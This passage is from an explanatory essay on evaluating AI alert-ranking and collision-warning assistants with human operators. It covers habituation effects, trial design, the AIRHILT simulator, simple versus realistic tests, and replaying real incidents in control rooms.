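The immediate effect is the change in results when people first use the advice. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before. Suppose an AI system that ranks alerts confuses operators at first and lowers their average score for ordering alerts by 0.10. With practice, they learn when to rely on it, which adds 0.25, for a net gain of 0.15. A one-day test would measure only the initial drop, and the company might reject the system.

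If the habituation effect is negative, researchers still need to know whether operators have started to accept the rankings without checking them or to ignore them, because the remedies differ. More reliable rankings might persuade operators who ignore the tool to use it again, but could further discourage those who accept its rankings from checking them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users. Researchers could also measure how often operators follow the AI's order when it is wrong.

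The timing of a tool's mistakes can also affect how people judge it. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early errors by an algorithm made people sceptical of its later advice. Two groups could therefore form different opinions of the same AI system because one saw its first serious mistake on the first day and the other in the sixth week. A short test covers only the start of operators' experience with a system.

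Wang and Baiocchi's trial design can measure these effects, but a trial with 12 weekly steps needs at least 24 people, one for each schedule of gaining, keeping or losing the advice. It needs many more to give precise results. The London railway control room that Dadashi and colleagues studied employed only about 12 operators.

The design also assumes that one person's use of the software doesn't affect another person's decisions. That may be reasonable for doctors who see separate patients, but operators in a control room share alerts and talk to one another. Someone without the AI ranking could learn it from a colleague. Researchers could assign whole crews to each schedule instead, but would need several times as many people. The software must also stay the same throughout the trial, which could be difficult if the developer of an AI product updates it regularly.

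### Building tests when real failures are scarce

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for testing AI assistants that warn pilots and air traffic controllers of possible collisions. An assistant can combine radio messages, camera images and aircraft positions, and people can play the pilot or the controller. The researchers list scarce failure data among the main obstacles to such tests. Dangerous events are rare and public datasets contain few of them, so developers have to construct scenarios with help from experts.

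Constructed scenarios include only the failures and consequences that someone anticipated. Boeing knew that MCAS might act wrongly, but its tests didn't reproduce the other effects of the sensor fault that could cause this. Garib and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing the gap between simulated scenarios and real incidents is still a significant challenge.

Their simulator makes some of this work cheaper because it runs on a single workstation. A full facility needs several pilot and controller stations and qualified staff, whose time is in demand. Each scenario has a seed, a starting number that reproduces exactly the same small variations in timing and position, so researchers can give two groups an identical near-collision or change one detail and run it again. The simulator uses simplified flight physics, and Garib and colleagues still consider physical facilities essential for later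 development and certification.

The first results cover only the assistant's performance. In scenarios where two aircraft were about to use the same runway space, the assistant gave its first warning after an average of about 7.7 seconds. Recognising speech took about 5.9 seconds and analysing camera images about 0.4. These figures would help a designer decide what to speed up, but they don't show whether a controller with other alerts already would notice the warning or prioritise it.

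### The case for simple tests

Simple tests still have advantages that realistic ones can't match, mainly that they can isolate causes. Causse and colleagues, for example, could separate the effect of hearing several different tones from that of a demanding flying task. An accident in which the crew was busy and several alarms sounded can't show how much each factor contributed.

Researchers can also repeat a simple test with new participants to check whether the result holds. They can make conditions as bad as they like without endangering anyone, whereas no refinery would let them start an alarm flood to study its operators. Simple tests are cheap, so they can include more people. Small samples have been a persistent weakness of the realistic experiments, and the Halden nuclear study had only six crews.

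A realistic test can even hide the effect of a weaker alarm display. The Halden operators may have compensated by using other screens. A simpler test could remove those screens, but its results would be less informative about the plant's overall performance.

A simple test is a problem only when people draw conclusions about something it left out. Boeing's test could show whether pilots were able to counter the stabiliser once they had noticed it moving, but not whether they would recognise the problem among several others. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) similarly allows for tests of a full flight, part of a flight or a single task, depending on the test's purpose.

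### Replaying a real incident without warning

A more faithful test could use a real incident and let it interrupt an ordinary shift. For a chemical plant, it might work like this:

1. Researchers choose several past incidents from plant records, including some that staff handled well. Famous accidents alone would give a distorted picture, and operators might recognise them.
2. They put the original faults into a simulator and check that it produces roughly the same alarms as the log. Simply playing back the log would not work, because the recorded alarms would keep coming even after an operator had fixed the problem.
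3. Experts who don't know how the incident ended decide which responses are reasonable at each stage. If they disagree, the researchers accept more than one answer.
4. Operators work full shifts in the simulator, with routine adjustments, phone calls, paperwork and the usual number of false alarms. They have agreed to take part in a study that may include emergencies, but they don't know on which shifts these will occur. On most shifts, nothing serious happens.
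5. A separate group of operators faces the same incidents in short sessions, after researchers have told them to expect an emergency.

The short sessions let researchers measure how misleading the results of the usual kind of test are. If both groups respond in much the same order, researchers can have more confidence in the cheaper short sessions. If the group on long shifts responds later or in a worse order, the difference shows how much to allow for fatigue and surprise together. Adding two more groups, one with a short session and no warning and the other with a long shift and a warning, would separate the effects of fatigue and surprise.

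The same method could test AI triage if the replay included the software's real mistakes at their real frequency. To collect these mistakes, researchers could first run the AI on live alerts and record its rankings without showing them to operators. Wang and Baiocchi describe this kind of silent use as a way to record what advice people would have received. The recorded errors would be more realistic than invented ones, and nobody would have relied on the software while it was making them.

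The main drawback is the amount of operators' time required. Suppose 24 operators each work ten twelve-hour shifts, two of which include an emergency. That takes 2,880 hours of operators' time and produces 48 emergencies. If the same people each faced six emergencies in a one-hour session, the researchers would see 144 in 24 hours of their time. Each emergency in the long study therefore takes 360 times as much operator time. Even in the long study, emergencies on one shift in five would be far more common than in most plants, and only each operator's first would be a complete surprise.

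Finding the right participants adds to the expense. GAMA considers airline pilots the closest match to the people who will fly an aircraft, but says that recruiting a representative group is costly and difficult to arrange. Manufacturers' test pilots are easier to find, but they are specially trained to evaluate aircraft and often know the design well. Control-room studies have a similar problem, because experienced operators can't run the plant while they are in the simulator.

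The tests also have ethical limits. Operators must consent to being surprised, and an emergency that seems real can distress them, so researchers should tell them beforehand that they can stop at any time. A false emergency in a working control room would be even more realistic, but it could distract staff from a real one. Researchers should therefore run the long shifts in a simulator, although everyone there knows that no one can get hurt.

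Some incidents can't be replayed because the necessary records are missing or private. For example, outside researchers could use invented numbers to simulate the surge in Waymo's request queue during the San Francisco power cut, but they couldn't check whether the simulated queue behaved like the real one without Waymo's records. Companies would need to share such logs, with personal details removed, before independent researchers could test how people rank requests from a stranded fleet.
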